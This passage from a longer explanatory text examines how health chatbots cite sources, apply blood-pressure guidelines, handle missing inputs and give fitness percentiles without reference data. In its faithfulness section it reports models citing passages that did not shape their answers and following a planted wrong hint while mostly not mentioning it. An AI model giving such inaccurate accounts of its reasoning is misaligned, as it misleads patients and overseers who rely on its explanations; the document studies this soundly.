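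The objection has some force for answers that doctors will read, because a doctor can supply the missing step and quoting a source for every such step would be tedious. Most patients, however, cannot tell an obvious step from a risky one. For example, a warning about values below 30 does not rule out a reduced dose at 45, so the reader has to know that 72 is well above the range where this matters. The stricter standard makes more sense for the public. Many unsupported additions are also not inferences at all, such as the 12th week of pregnancy, which nobody can work out from a dose of 81 mg.

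### Testing whether the source shaped the answer

Citations can score high for support even when the sources had no influence on the answer. In one test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer biomedical questions without search or citations. A retrieval program then attached three PubMed papers to each statement. Citation recall was 79.7% and precision was 81.0%, but every citation was unfaithful because the model had finished writing before the program retrieved any papers.

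*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) sets three conditions for a faithful citation. The model must have retrieved the document, and the document must both support the statement and have had a causal effect on it. Only an experiment can establish the causal effect.

The most direct way to test whether a claim depends on its cited source is to change the source. Suppose a model cites a paper for the claim that eating less salt lowers blood pressure. An experimenter reverses the result in the model's copy of the paper and asks the question again. If the model repeats the claim with the same link instead of reporting the opposite, the claim did not depend on that result. The test is less clear for well-known facts, because a model may have good reason to distrust a paper that contradicts everything else it has learned. A threshold from a new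 guideline would make a better test, because the model is unlikely to have learned it in training.

Removing a source is simpler but can also mislead. If two retrieved papers contain the same finding, removing only one of them may not change the answer, even though the model used both.

Wallat and colleagues had Command R+, a model built to answer from retrieved documents, answer general questions using five Wikipedia passages. They then added a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to a document the model had not cited, and asked again. The phrase alone does not support the answer, so a model that cites by meaning should ignore it. Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was on an unrelated topic and in 57% when it was a relevant passage. The researchers call this post-rationalization, meaning that the model answers from memory and then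 looks for a document that seems to match.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the passage about Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the Ledger passage was still among its sources.

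The control ran the same test without the added words. It made no difference for passages that the model had not cited before, because removing the words restores the original input. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the added words moved between 9% and 15% of citations, and on a fourth set based on other web pages they moved 3%. The control mattered a great deal for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence, because the model had cited all of them without the added words too. The fact that it still cited 79% to 90% of them somewhere in its answer after the researchers added the words therefore doesn't show that the words caused those citations. Wallat and colleagues reported 55% for passages of this kind without running this control, so their figure is hard to interpret.

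The moved citations also have a more charitable reading. Under the prompt, the model had to answer from the passages, and after the change the cartoon passage contained the words of the claim. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing it could count as following instructions, and they did not check by hand how often this reading applies. The experiment shows that a few matching words can determine which passage the model cites, but it is weaker evidence about where the answer came from. In the Ledger example, the answer stayed the same throughout.

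The same study tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was slightly worse on one set of questions. This is unsurprising, because a correct answer earned the reward whichever passage the agent cited.

These tests used general questions, but Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran related experiments in medicine in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*. They tested the reasoning that models give for their answers, not the sources they cite. They gave 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam to ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked each model to explain its answer step by step. They then blanked out one step at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer, which the researchers take as a sign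 that the models often did not rely on the steps they stated. But exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model that used all of them could lose one and still reach the same answer.

In a second experiment, which gives stronger evidence, the researchers added a line to the question that named a wrong option as the correct answer. Without hints, the models answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly. With the wrong hint, ChatGPT-5 chose the named option 74% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, and the other two almost never did. If models treat retrieved pages the same way, a health answer could depend on a page it does not cite.

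## Guidelines named but not applied

In sentence (c), the chatbot tells the man that his blood pressure of 132/84 calls for medication under the American Heart Association guideline. The guideline is real and 130/80 is one of its main thresholds, so a reader who looks it up may well be reassured. But the recommendation also specifies which people with that blood pressure should start medication, and when.

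Criteria application means checking each condition of a recommendation against facts about the person. A chatbot that names a guideline for its authority without doing this has produced a pseudo-evidence citation. The term also covers naming a study to support a claim that did not come from that study. Quoting the guideline word for word doesn't solve the problem, because the quotation contains the rule but no facts about the person.

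### The parts of a recommendation

Medical societies appoint panels of experts to review the evidence on a disease and write recommendations for doctors. The current American guideline on blood pressure, by Jones, Ferdinand and colleagues (2025), is the *Guideline for the Prevention, Detection, Evaluation and Management of High Blood Pressure*. It has eight recommendations on when to start medication. One is for adults with hypertension (high blood pressure) who do not have cardiovascular disease but have an increased risk of it:

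| Part | What the recommendation requires |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults with hypertension and no cardiovascular disease, but with diabetes, chronic kidney disease or a high risk score |
| Threshold | Average systolic pressure (the first number) of 130 mmHg or more |
| Measurement | An average of at least two readings on each of at least two occasions |
| Risk score | A ten-year risk of 7.5% or more, calculated with the PREVENT equations |
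| Exclusions | Pregnant patients have separate recommendations, and frail older patients need an individual assessment |
| Strength | Class 1, the strongest of the guideline's grades |

These parts are scattered through a long document. The threshold is in a table of recommendations, the rules on measurement come many pages earlier, and the note on frail patients is under a flow chart. A chatbot that retrieves only the passage with the threshold will miss the rest.

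Even the guideline's summary of changes differs slightly from its full text. In the summary, this recommendation applies when systolic pressure is at least 130 and diastolic pressure (the second number) is at least 80. The full text has a separate recommendation for each number, so either is enough. A reading of 132/84 qualifies under both versions, but 134/76 qualifies only under the full text.

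A chatbot is justified in saying "according to the guideline" only if it has checked every part of the guideline that could change the result for the person in question.

### What the guideline requires at 132/84

Blood pressure of 130 to 139 systolic or 80 to 89 diastolic is stage 1 hypertension, and anything higher is stage 2. For stage 2, the guideline recommends medication for all adults. If the man's average is 132/84, he has stage 1 hypertension, and the recommendation depends on his health:

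- If he has had a stroke or has coronary heart disease or heart failure, he should start medication.
- If he has diabetes, chronic kidney disease or a ten-year risk of at least 7.5%, he should also start medication.
- If none of these apply, he should first try lifestyle changes for three to six months, then start medication if his average is still at least 130 systolic or 80 diastolic.

The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know*, a one-page summary, gives the same thresholds. So does the American College of Cardiology's *High Blood Pressure Focus of New ACC/AHA Guideline* (2025) for people at lower risk.

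All of these recommendations use an average, but the log has only one reading. Blood pressure varies unpredictably from one measurement to the next, so Jones and colleagues call a single reading "inadequate for clinical decision-making". They also recommend confirming suspected hypertension outside the clinic, either with a device worn for about 24 hours or with home readings over days or weeks. The man's monitor could provide the home readings if it has a correctly sized arm cuff and has passed a formal accuracy test. The guideline advises against using cuffless devices, including smartwatches, for diagnosis.

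More readings could strengthen the case for medication or remove it. A home average of 135/85 corresponds to 140/90 in a clinic, the level at which the guideline recommends medication for everyone with hypertension. His one reading is 3 and 1 mmHg below that. A home average under 130/80 would put him below the threshold for medication.

For people aged 30 to 79, the PREVENT equations estimate the chance of a heart attack, stroke or heart failure over the next ten years. The man has entered his age and sex, but the equations also need information such as his cholesterol, kidney function, smoking and statin use. *Shifting Thresholds* used interviews, physical measurements and blood tests to calculate PREVENT scores for participants in a US health survey.

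| What the guideline requires | What the chatbot had |
|---|---|
| Age within the range of PREVENT | Yes, from his profile (45) |
| An average of repeated readings | One reading |
| A validated monitor with a cuff | Nothing about the monitor's accuracy or cuff |
| Whether he already takes blood pressure medication | Nothing |
| Whether he has cardiovascular disease | Nothing |
| Whether he has diabetes or chronic kidney disease | Nothing |
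| PREVENT risk | Age, sex and one blood pressure reading, but no blood tests or smoking history |
| Three to six months of lifestyle changes, if his risk is low | Nothing |

Any of four men could have produced this log. The first averages 124/76 over the next two weeks and does not need medication. The second averages 132/84 and has diabetes, so he should start now. The third has the same average as the second, no other conditions and a ten-year risk of 3%, so he should try lifestyle changes first. The fourth is like the third but has already exercised and eaten less salt for six months, so he should start medication. The chatbot did not have enough information to distinguish these cases, so it could neither apply the recommendation nor rule it out.

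If his average is 132/84 and he has none of the listed conditions, he probably belongs in the third group. According to Jones and colleagues, about three quarters of US adults with untreated systolic pressure of 130 to 139 have a risk below 7.5%. Risk rises with age, and at 45 he is fairly young for this group. But this is a guess about men like him, and sentence (c) is more definite and contradicts it.

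The log also contains no guideline text, so even the threshold must have come from the model's training. If the guideline had been in its context, the chatbot could have told him that one home reading was in the stage 1 range, and that he would need more readings and some facts about his health to find out whether the guideline recommends medication.

### How conditions get lost

Sentence (c) doesn't indicate that anything is missing. *From Scores to Steps* (2025), which grades medical calculations step by step, counts it as an error when an answer goes ahead without all the inputs a formula needs. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) has a similar standard for open-ended answers: the model should acknowledge the gap, express uncertainty or ask a question, rather than answer as if it had all the information.

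In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026), an emergency physician, measured what happens when a system silently fills in missing information. The test used 1,200 invented emergency notes and six clinical calculators, including the HEART score, which classes patients with chest pain as low risk (0 to 3 points), moderate (4 to 6) or high (7 or more). A language model read each note and marked every input as present, absent or unknown. A program then worked out the lowest and highest scores still possible.

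Suppose a patient has 2 points and the only unknown is troponin, a blood marker of heart damage worth up to 2 more. The total could be from 2 to 4, which covers both low and moderate risk, so someone has to get the troponin result. If the patient instead has 0 points, the total can't exceed 2, and the risk is low whatever the result. Sentence (c) resembles the first case because the unknowns leave several recommendations open.

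When the program asked a simulated doctor for the facts that could change the category, it classified 99.4% of patients correctly and put 0.1% in a category that was too low. When it treated missing facts as normal, it classified 91.2% correctly and put 8.5% in a category that was too low. Vera Zúñiga had deliberately made half of the notes inconclusive, so 8.5% is not an estimate for everyday practice. But real notes had gaps too, and only 52% of 584 published case reports contained enough information to determine the category. For the HEART score, only 13% did. Treating missing facts as normal gave the right category for 69% of all the reports and 22% of those on the HEART score.

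A chatbot can also apply a rule to the wrong population, and so can people who write software. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) audited MedCalc-Bench, a widely used test of clinical calculation, and found that the benchmark's code for a kidney function equation used the women's constant, 0.7, for men. The correct value for men is 0.9.

Guidelines also differ by region. According to *The "Lower Is Better" Debate in Hypertension Management*, the 2024 European guideline defines hypertension as 140/90 or more. A man who averages 132/84 in a clinic therefore has hypertension under the American definition but not under the European one. If an answer refers only to "the guideline", the reader can't tell which definition was used.

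The edition can change the recommendation too. Under the 2017 American guideline, people at lower risk did not need medication until their blood pressure reached 140/90. Under the 2025 edition that replaced it, they should start medication if they are still at 130/80 or above after the lifestyle trial. *Implications of the 2025 AHA/ACC high blood pressure guidelines* lists this among the most prominent changes. A low-risk man who still averages 132/84 after six months of lifestyle changes should start medication under the 2025 edition but would not need it under the 2017 one.

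The 2017 edition also used older risk equations, which predicted about twice the actual risk in a recent sample of 3.3 million US adults. A model's training data probably contains far more text about the 2017 edition because it was in force for eight years. Krohn-Grimberghe saw a form of this problem in tests, where models working from memory sometimes used a different version of a formula from the one the benchmark required, such as a formula for kidney function or the severity of liver disease.

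Another mistake is to turn a conditional recommendation into a rule, as sentence (c) does by leaving out the lifestyle trial. Experts sometimes weaken a recommendation instead. In a commentary on the *guideline for the prevention, detection, evaluation and management of high blood pressure*, European kidney specialists describe medication for lower-risk people after the lifestyle trial as "reasonable", a word the guideline uses for a weaker class of recommendation. This recommendation is class 1, for which the guideline uses "recommended".

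Finally, an answer can mention a risk score that nobody calculated. A chatbot might write "given your ten-year risk" when the log has no cholesterol result and no call to a calculator. Calculation benchmarks always ask for the number, so they measure how often a model gets it right but not how often a model mentions a score without calculating it.

### Calculating scores from patient notes

MedCalc-Bench has 1,100 questions, 20 for each of 55 calculators, according to *Medmarks* (2026). Each question pairs a patient note with a request for one value. The notes are real, anonymised cases from medical papers. The answer must be exact for calculators that add up points for the criteria a patient meets, and within 5% for those that use an equation.

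On a public leaderboard, the best score for models without special tools was only 34.8%, which DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both reached. Krohn-Grimberghe suspected that the main problem was remembering formulas, which doctors don't have to do, and repeated the test with the formula or scoring rules in the prompt.

| Model | Questions | Formula from memory | Formula in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
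| GLM-4.6V | 1,100 | 51.9% | 81.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 275 | 36.0% | 85.5% |

Both models could run Python code, and GLM-4.6V may have done so even in the first condition, which would explain its higher starting score. Even with some extra guidance on the steps, GLM-4.6V got 198 questions wrong. A stronger model, GPT-5.2-Thinking, solved 140 of these with search and tools. If it also solved every question GLM-4.6V got right, its accuracy on the whole test would be about 95%. Some of the remaining errors came from faults in the benchmark. The audit found more than 20 mistakes in the benchmark's code, including a misspelled variable that removed the points for liver disease from every patient who had it.

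Most of the difficulty therefore disappears when the model has the formula and a way to do the arithmetic, so there is little reason for a chatbot that mentions PREVENT not to use a calculator. But a model can still reach a correct total through incorrect steps. In one result listed by Krohn-Grimberghe, GPT-4o's score fell from 62.7% to 43.6% when the grading covered each step.

MedCalc-Bench is also easier than a real conversation because it names the value to calculate, whereas the man only asked, "How is my heart?" Newer benchmarks are broader. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) has over 700 calculation tasks, and *MedCalc-Pro* (2026) has 2,268 questions. Some of the *MedCalc-Pro* questions don't name the calculator, and some use the result of one calculation as an input to another. Sentence (c) needs a similar series of steps. A blood test gives creatinine, an equation turns creatinine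 into kidney function, PREVENT turns kidney function and other facts into a risk, and the guideline turns the risk into a recommendation.

Second, the benchmark treats anything the note does not mention as absent or normal. A model could get a perfect score and still make the mistake in sentence (c), because the test rewards filling gaps with normal values.

### Following a guideline's decision path

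Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether models follow whole guidelines. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) collected 3,418 guidelines from nine countries and regions and two international organisations. They extracted 32,155 recommendations and generated a conversation for each. Eight models then had to identify the recommendation applied in a conversation, name the guideline it came from, and continue a conversation in a way that followed it.

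| Model | Identified the recommendation | Named the guideline | Followed the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

The smallest models identified recommendations about as well as GPT-5 but followed them much less often, so recognising a recommendation is evidently easier than applying it. The low scores for naming the guideline are also relevant to sentence (c). A model may reproduce the content of a recommendation but attribute it to the wrong organisation or edition, so the guideline's name in an answer is weak evidence of where the advice came from.

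An LLM judge scored the answers, and its agreement with clinicians ranged from good to very good depending on the task (Cohen's kappa of 0.62 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). All eight models date from August 2025 or earlier. The test can't show whether a model that scored low for following recommendations didn't remember the rule or didn't apply it.

In *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave models the guideline, so the models didn't have to recall it. They used GPT-5.2 to turn 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines into decision trees, in which each branch is a condition and each end point a decision, and to invent a patient for every path through each tree. They tested sixteen models on 7,458 such cases in two formats. In one, the model received all the facts about the patient at once. In the other, it had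 to ask for them one question at a time before making a decision.

| Model | Correct with all facts given | Correct when the model had to ask | Conversations completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.4% | 45.4% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 75.8% | 26.6% | 95.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.1% | 28.7% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 23.7% | 74.8% |

Across all sixteen models, accuracy fell by an average of 40.5 percentage points when they had to ask for the facts. Some of this drop occurred because models failed to follow the test's format. GPT-5.4 did not properly complete a quarter of its conversations. Even excluding those, it was right at most 32% of the time, about half its score when given all the facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed nearly every conversation and still lost 30 points.

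The second form is closer to how people use health chatbots. They rarely volunteer every fact a guideline requires, often because they don't know which facts it requires. The drop suggests that, even with the guideline at hand, a large part of the difficulty is identifying which facts are missing.

Chen and colleagues also compared each model's steps with the guideline's, using a mismatch score that rises when a model leaves steps out, adds unnecessary ones or changes their order. When the models were given all the facts, GPT-5.4 had the lowest mismatch (28.4%) but was less accurate than Qwen3-235B, which had a mismatch of 41.2%. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the right decision after skipping some steps and reversing others. A model that reaches the right decision this way may reach the wrong one for a patient who differs on a condition it skipped.

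Models can do much better when someone has already spelled out the conditions. In the emergency notes test, Vera Zúñiga also let Claude Opus 5.5 handle the whole task, with a list of the inputs and a calculator it could run. It classified 99.6% of patients correctly and answered too early in 0.2% of cases. When the simulated doctor sometimes gave wrong answers or none, accuracy fell to 83.5% and early answers rose to 2.7%. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Claude Opus 5.5 is a newer model and the scores are simpler than most guidelines. Still, having a short list of required inputs probably explains a good part of the better result.

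### When departing from a guideline is sound judgement

Doctors also apply guidelines loosely. Few work through every condition on paper, and many have prescribed blood pressure medication without calculating a risk score, so it might seem unfair to demand more from a chatbot. The benchmarks don't show how models compare with doctors at applying guidelines, because in both guideline studies people checked the scoring but did not take the test.

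Some decisions that seem to apply a guideline loosely are sound because the skipped step could not have changed them. A doctor whose patient has diabetes and an average blood pressure of 136/86 doesn't need PREVENT, since diabetes alone puts the patient in the group that should start medication. Doctors also have information they don't write down each time. For example, one who prescribes at 132/84 may have seen a year of readings and last month's blood tests.

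Other departures are deliberate, and the guideline allows for them. According to its preamble, the recommendations suit most patients in most circumstances and "should not replace clinical judgment". For adults under 30, who are too young for PREVENT, medication is an option after lifestyle changes, but the evidence is limited. For patients aged 80 or over, the doctor has to judge whether the benefits outweigh the harms and whether treatment fits the patient's goals. A frail woman of 86 who gets dizzy when she stands up might reasonably accept a higher blood pressure to avoid a fall. The European guideline explicitly allows more lenient targets for patients like her.

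In each of these cases, the doctor knows the relevant facts and can give a reason specific to the patient. Failing to ask about diabetes is different because it leaves no basis for deciding whether the recommendation fits. Doctors sometimes make this mistake too.

A chatbot could also depart from a guideline openly, by stating what the guideline recommends and why this person may be an exception. Sentence (c) instead attributes the decision to the guideline. The man could reasonably think that someone had checked the conditions, and he might ask his doctor for a prescription based on one reading.

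## Percentiles and population comparisons without a reference dataset

In sentence (a), the chatbot tells the man that his VO2 max of 36 puts him in the bottom 20% of men his age. The first call in the log retrieved the 36 from his watch. The log contains no data on other men, so the chatbot had his value but nothing to compare it with.

A reader can look up a doubtful reference by its title, but "the bottom 20%" doesn't name a study or a dataset. To check the figure, the reader has to guess which men the chatbot was comparing the user with, and the result depends heavily on that guess.

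### What a percentile needs

A percentile for one person needs four things:

- a named reference dataset, meaning values that someone measured in a known group of people
- a group within it that matches the person in age, sex and health
- values that come from the same measuring method as the person's own
- a calculation that places the person's value among the others

With the full dataset, the calculation is a count:

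percentile of x = 100 × (number of values at or below x) ÷ (number of values in the group)

If 48 of 120 men have a VO2 max of 36 or less, 36 is at the 40th percentile.

Researchers often publish only a summary of the group, such as its mean and its standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread around the mean. If the values follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, these two numbers are enough:

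z = (x − mean) ÷ standard deviation

percentile of x = 100 × Φ(z)

Here z is the distance from the mean in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies at or below that point. Any spreadsheet can calculate Φ(z). Half the values lie at or below z = 0, and about 16% lie at or below z = −1.

Fitness values follow a normal distribution only roughly. *Normative reference values for estimated cardiorespiratory fitness* (Ingle, Rigby and colleagues, 2020) reports that values from about 12,000 British adults were skewed and had to be converted to logarithms to make them close to normal. Percentiles calculated from a mean and standard deviation can therefore be a few points off.

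### One reading, four percentiles

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose the reference group has a mean VO2 max of 38 and a standard deviation of 8. The man's 36 gives z = −0.25, which puts him at the 40th percentile. If the mean is 44 instead, z = −1 and he is at the 16th. Sentence (a) would be true with a mean of 44 but badly wrong with a mean of 38.

Now suppose that the watch reads 13% too low. His true value would be 36 ÷ 0.87, or about 41.4, and both percentiles would rise by more than 20 points:

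| Mean of the reference group | If 36 is correct | If the true value is 41.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 40th | 66th |
| 44 | 16th | 37th |

A percentile is also less precise when the group is small. For a percentile from a count, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the percentile as a fraction and n is the number of people. With 120 people, the 40th percentile has a margin of about 9 points, so the man could be anywhere from the 31st to the 49th. With 1,300 people, the margin is less than 3 points. The margin covers only chance differences in who was sampled, so a larger dataset doesn't help if it describes the wrong people or a different kind of measurement.

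### What real fitness data show

The main American source is the Fitness Registry and the Importance of Exercise National Database (FRIEND). Kaminsky (2023), one of its founders, traces it to a 2013 policy statement in which the American Heart Association called for a national registry. Researchers knew by then that fitness was an important marker of health, but they lacked reference standards for interpreting test results. Laboratories contribute tests in which people exercise as hard as they can on a treadmill or stationary bicycle while a machine analyses their breath. The registry now holds more than 126,000 tests from around the world, according to *Obesity and Ventilatory Responses During Exercise*, and the American College of Sports Medicine uses the registry's percentiles in its exercise testing guidelines.

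*Cardiorespiratory fitness data from 18,189 participants who underwent treadmill cardiopulmonary exercise testing* (Rossi Neto, Tebexreni and colleagues, 2019) compares FRIEND's 2015 figures with those from other countries and from the Cooper Clinic in the United States. The table below uses the paper's figures for men aged 40 to 49 to estimate the percentile of a VO2 max of 36 in each group. The estimates for the first three groups are interpolated from published percentiles, and those for the two Norwegian groups are calculated from the mean and standard deviation.

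| Reference group | Men aged 40–49 | Source of the VO2 max values | Percentile of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRIEND, United States | 1,327 | Breath analysis | 42nd |
| Cooper Clinic, United States | Not stated | Estimates from treadmill performance | 26th |
| Fleury laboratory, Brazil | 4,383 | Breath analysis | 25th |
| Norway, smaller study | 91 | Breath analysis | 24th |
| Norway, larger study | 536 | Breath analysis | 7th |

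The man is in the bottom 20% of only one of these groups, the larger Norwegian one. In the American registry he is a little below the middle. (The normal approximation would put him at the 39th percentile there instead of the 42nd.)

Rossi Neto and colleagues speculate that countries may differ because of training, heredity, income and sports culture. Some of the gap probably comes from how people got into each dataset. The Brazilian data came from a private laboratory whose clients were better off than most Brazilians, and the British adults had accepted a free health check from their employer. *Trends in cardiorespiratory fitness among apparently healthy adults* describes a cohort from the American Midwest, 95% non-Hispanic white, whose members had signed up for an exercise programme, a fitness test or research. The groups in the table also leave out people with known heart disease. "Men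 his age" therefore means apparently healthy men who had a fitness test, and they may well be fitter than men in general.

FRIEND's own figures have also changed. *Updated Reference Standards for Cardiorespiratory Fitness Measured with Cardiopulmonary Exercise Testing* (Kaminsky, Arena and colleagues, 2022) reports new percentiles from 22,379 tests at 34 American laboratories. The new treadmill standards are 1.5 to 4.6 lower than those from 2015, and the team considers them more representative of the US population. The 2015 median for men in their forties was 37.8. If it fell by an amount in that range, the new median is between 33.2 and 36.3, and a man with 36 is about average or better.

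The registry has separate tables for each sex and each decade of age, and using the wrong one can change the percentile substantially. In the 2015 figures, a VO2 max of 36 is at about the 17th percentile for men in their twenties, the 62nd for men in their fifties and the 84th for women in their forties. A man who stays at 36 would move up about 20 percentile points when he turns 50, because he would be compared with an older group. The registry also has separate tables for treadmills and bicycles, because people typically reach a VO2 max 10% to 20% lower on a bicycle.

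Global standards would not remove the need to choose a group. Peterman, Arena and colleagues (2019) combined data from several countries in *Development of Global Reference Standards for Directly Measured Cardiorespiratory Fitness* and still found differences between the countries.

### Comparing a watch with a laboratory

The 36 is an estimate from a watch, although all of this assumes it is a laboratory value. An Apple Watch, for example, bases its estimate on heart rate during outdoor walks, runs and hikes, and on the wearer's age, sex, height and weight. Heat, hills, caffeine or a heavy bag can raise the heart rate and make the wearer appear less fit.

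The 13% in the illustration is close to a result in *Investigating the accuracy of Apple Watch VO2 max measurements* (Lambe, O’Grady and colleagues, 2025), which compared watch estimates with laboratory tests in 28 mostly fit adults. The estimates were off by an average of 13.31%, counting errors in either direction. On average, they were too low by 6.07, or about 12% of the laboratory mean. Apple's own validation found a much smaller average error, of 1.2 to 1.4, according to *Assessing the Accuracy of Smartwatch-Based Estimation of Maximum Oxygen Uptake*.

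A fixed correction of 12% or 13% would not make the man's percentile accurate, because the error varies so much between people. Lambe, Schumann and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of VO2 max Estimates From Apple Watch Series 10*, tested a newer watch on 35 people and looked up both results in FRIEND, using bands ten percentiles wide. The watch put 5 people (14%) in the right band. It was off by one band for 12 people and by two or more for the other 18.

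Most people in that study were young and very fit. For the ten less fit participants, the watch read 2.41 too low on average, but the limits of agreement, which should contain about 95% of the differences, ran from 11.51 too low to 6.69 too high. If those limits applied to the man, his laboratory value could be anywhere from about 29 to about 48, which are the 17th and 80th percentiles in the 2015 FRIEND table. Ten people, most of them in their early twenties, are weak evidence for this range, but these studies don't seem to offer a better figure for a 45-year-old.

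Comparing his watch reading with readings from other men's watches might be fairer, because an error that affects all the watches equally would cancel out. Errors specific to him would remain. A dataset of those readings would describe men who wear that watch and exercise outdoors with it. The dataset would also have to be in the log, and sentence (a) would have to make clear that it compares him with those men.

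### How laboratories establish a normal range

A blood test result usually comes with a reference interval, the range that holds the middle 95% of values in a defined healthy group. Calling a result "normal" compares it with that group, so the claim needs a dataset just as a percentile does.

Many laboratories set reference intervals using a guideline from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute. They recruit healthy people, measure them all with the same method, and rank the results. The lower limit is the 2.5th percentile and the upper limit is the 97.5th. According to *Normal Laboratory Reference Intervals among Healthy Adults*, a study from Botswana, the guideline recommends at least 120 people, or 120 men and 120 women if results differ by sex.

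A reference interval also needs a definition of "healthy." *Establishment of Reference Intervals for Lithium Heparin Plasma Potassium in Adults* enrolled 416 people who had come for a check-up. It excluded unsuitable samples and anyone with recent surgery, recent medication, pregnancy, a chronic disease or abnormal routine results, then calculated the interval from the remaining 296 people.

With 120 people, only about three lie beyond each limit, so the limits are uncertain. *Establishment and Application of a Quantitative Lipemia Index* reports an interval from 126 donors for a measure of fat in blood samples. The upper limit was 0.240, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.210 to 0.258. A result of 0.250 would be outside the published range but could easily be inside a range calculated from another 126 donors.

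The laboratory guideline calls for separate reference ranges for different groups only when the separation is clinically useful or has a good physiological basis, according to *Genotype-specific reference interval of haptoglobin tests in a Chinese population*. In that study, women had slightly more haptoglobin (a blood protein) than men. The difference was very unlikely to be due to chance, but it was too small to justify separate ranges. Other tests do need separate ranges. *Reference intervals for peripheral blood neutrophil CD64 index and monocyte HLA-DR* describes testing which groups could be merged, then checking each age group's range on 40 more healthy adults. A range was accepted if fewer than 5% of those adults fell outside it.

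By definition, one healthy person in twenty has a result outside the interval. If a healthy person has six independent tests, the chance that at least one result falls outside is about 26%. An interval from healthy people also doesn't show how many sick people have results inside it. Lab Tests Online UK's *Liver Blood Tests* warns that patients with serious liver disease can have normal results, and that conditions outside the liver can cause abnormal ones.

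### Google's summaries of "normal" liver tests

In January 2026, *The Guardian* reported misleading health information in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries written by a language model that appear above search results. One overview answered "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" with a long list of numbers and little context, and did not account for the reader's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026).

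The British Liver Trust (2026) had noticed the problem in early 2025. Liver disease often has no symptoms until a late stage, so people depend on tests to find it. The charity's chief executive, Pamela Healy, warned that the ranges in the summaries could differ drastically from the correct ones, and that someone with serious disease might see a "normal" result and skip a follow-up appointment. The reports include no case of a patient harmed this way.

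Google removed the summary for that question and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests". Gizmodo tried both and got ordinary search excerpts. But The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* reported that shorter queries such as "lft reference range" still produced a summary. Google said it was reviewing those too.

Google did not comment on the individual removals. It said its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances the information was not inaccurate and high-quality websites supported it. Google and its critics could both be right about the same summary, because a range copied correctly from a good hospital's website has citation support but can still be wrong for a reader whose laboratory uses another method or whose age group has a different range. Vanessa Hebditch, the charity's policy director, said the numbers "might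 not even be the right ones for their test". Unlike sentence (a), the summaries may have had a real source, and the mistake was applying it to everyone who asked.

The safest range to use is the one printed beside the result, because the laboratory chose it for its own method. Hebditch also complained that the summaries did not warn that people with serious liver disease can have normal results, a problem that using the right range would not have fixed.

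The charity, now called Liver UK (2026), has since joined Cancer Research UK, the British Heart Foundation and others in asking the UK government for safety standards for AI health information. It is still concerned that AI answers can include information from other countries that is wrong for people in the UK.

### The Washington Post's test of ChatGPT Health and Claude

Also in January 2026, a technology columnist at *The Washington Post* gave ChatGPT Health ten years of his Apple Watch data, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. He asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity, and the chatbot gave him an F. The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted the column as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*.

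The columnist's doctor disagreed, saying his patient's risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for a further fitness test to prove the chatbot wrong. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute who studies AI in medicine, called the assessment "baseless" and said the product was not ready to give any medical advice.

When the columnist questioned the grade, ChatGPT described it as "a blunt, heuristic readout from device-only data" and suggested connecting his medical records. He did, and asked for a grade for his cardiovascular health over the decade. The grade rose to a D. When he repeated the question several times, the grades ranged from F to B.

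Anthropic launched a similar feature for its chatbot, Claude, a few days after ChatGPT Health. Claude gave him a C, and its grades ranged from C to B− when he repeated the question.

A letter grade is a vaguer form of percentile. It implies a scale and a group of people who would get an A, but neither chatbot appears to have had a dataset that defined them. Looking up the same value in the same table always gives the same result, so if a grade moves from F to B within a few conversations, either the scale or the information behind it must have changed. The columnist found signs that the information changed. ChatGPT repeatedly failed to retain his age, his sex and some recent vital signs, and it sometimes didn't use blood tests it could read. The correct row of a fitness table depends on age and sex, and the FRIEND figures for 36 show how much the wrong row can change a result.

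Repeating a question is an easy way to expose a comparison that isn't based on reference data, because the answer may change. A consistent answer doesn't show that the comparison is based on data, since a model can also give the same invented percentile every time.

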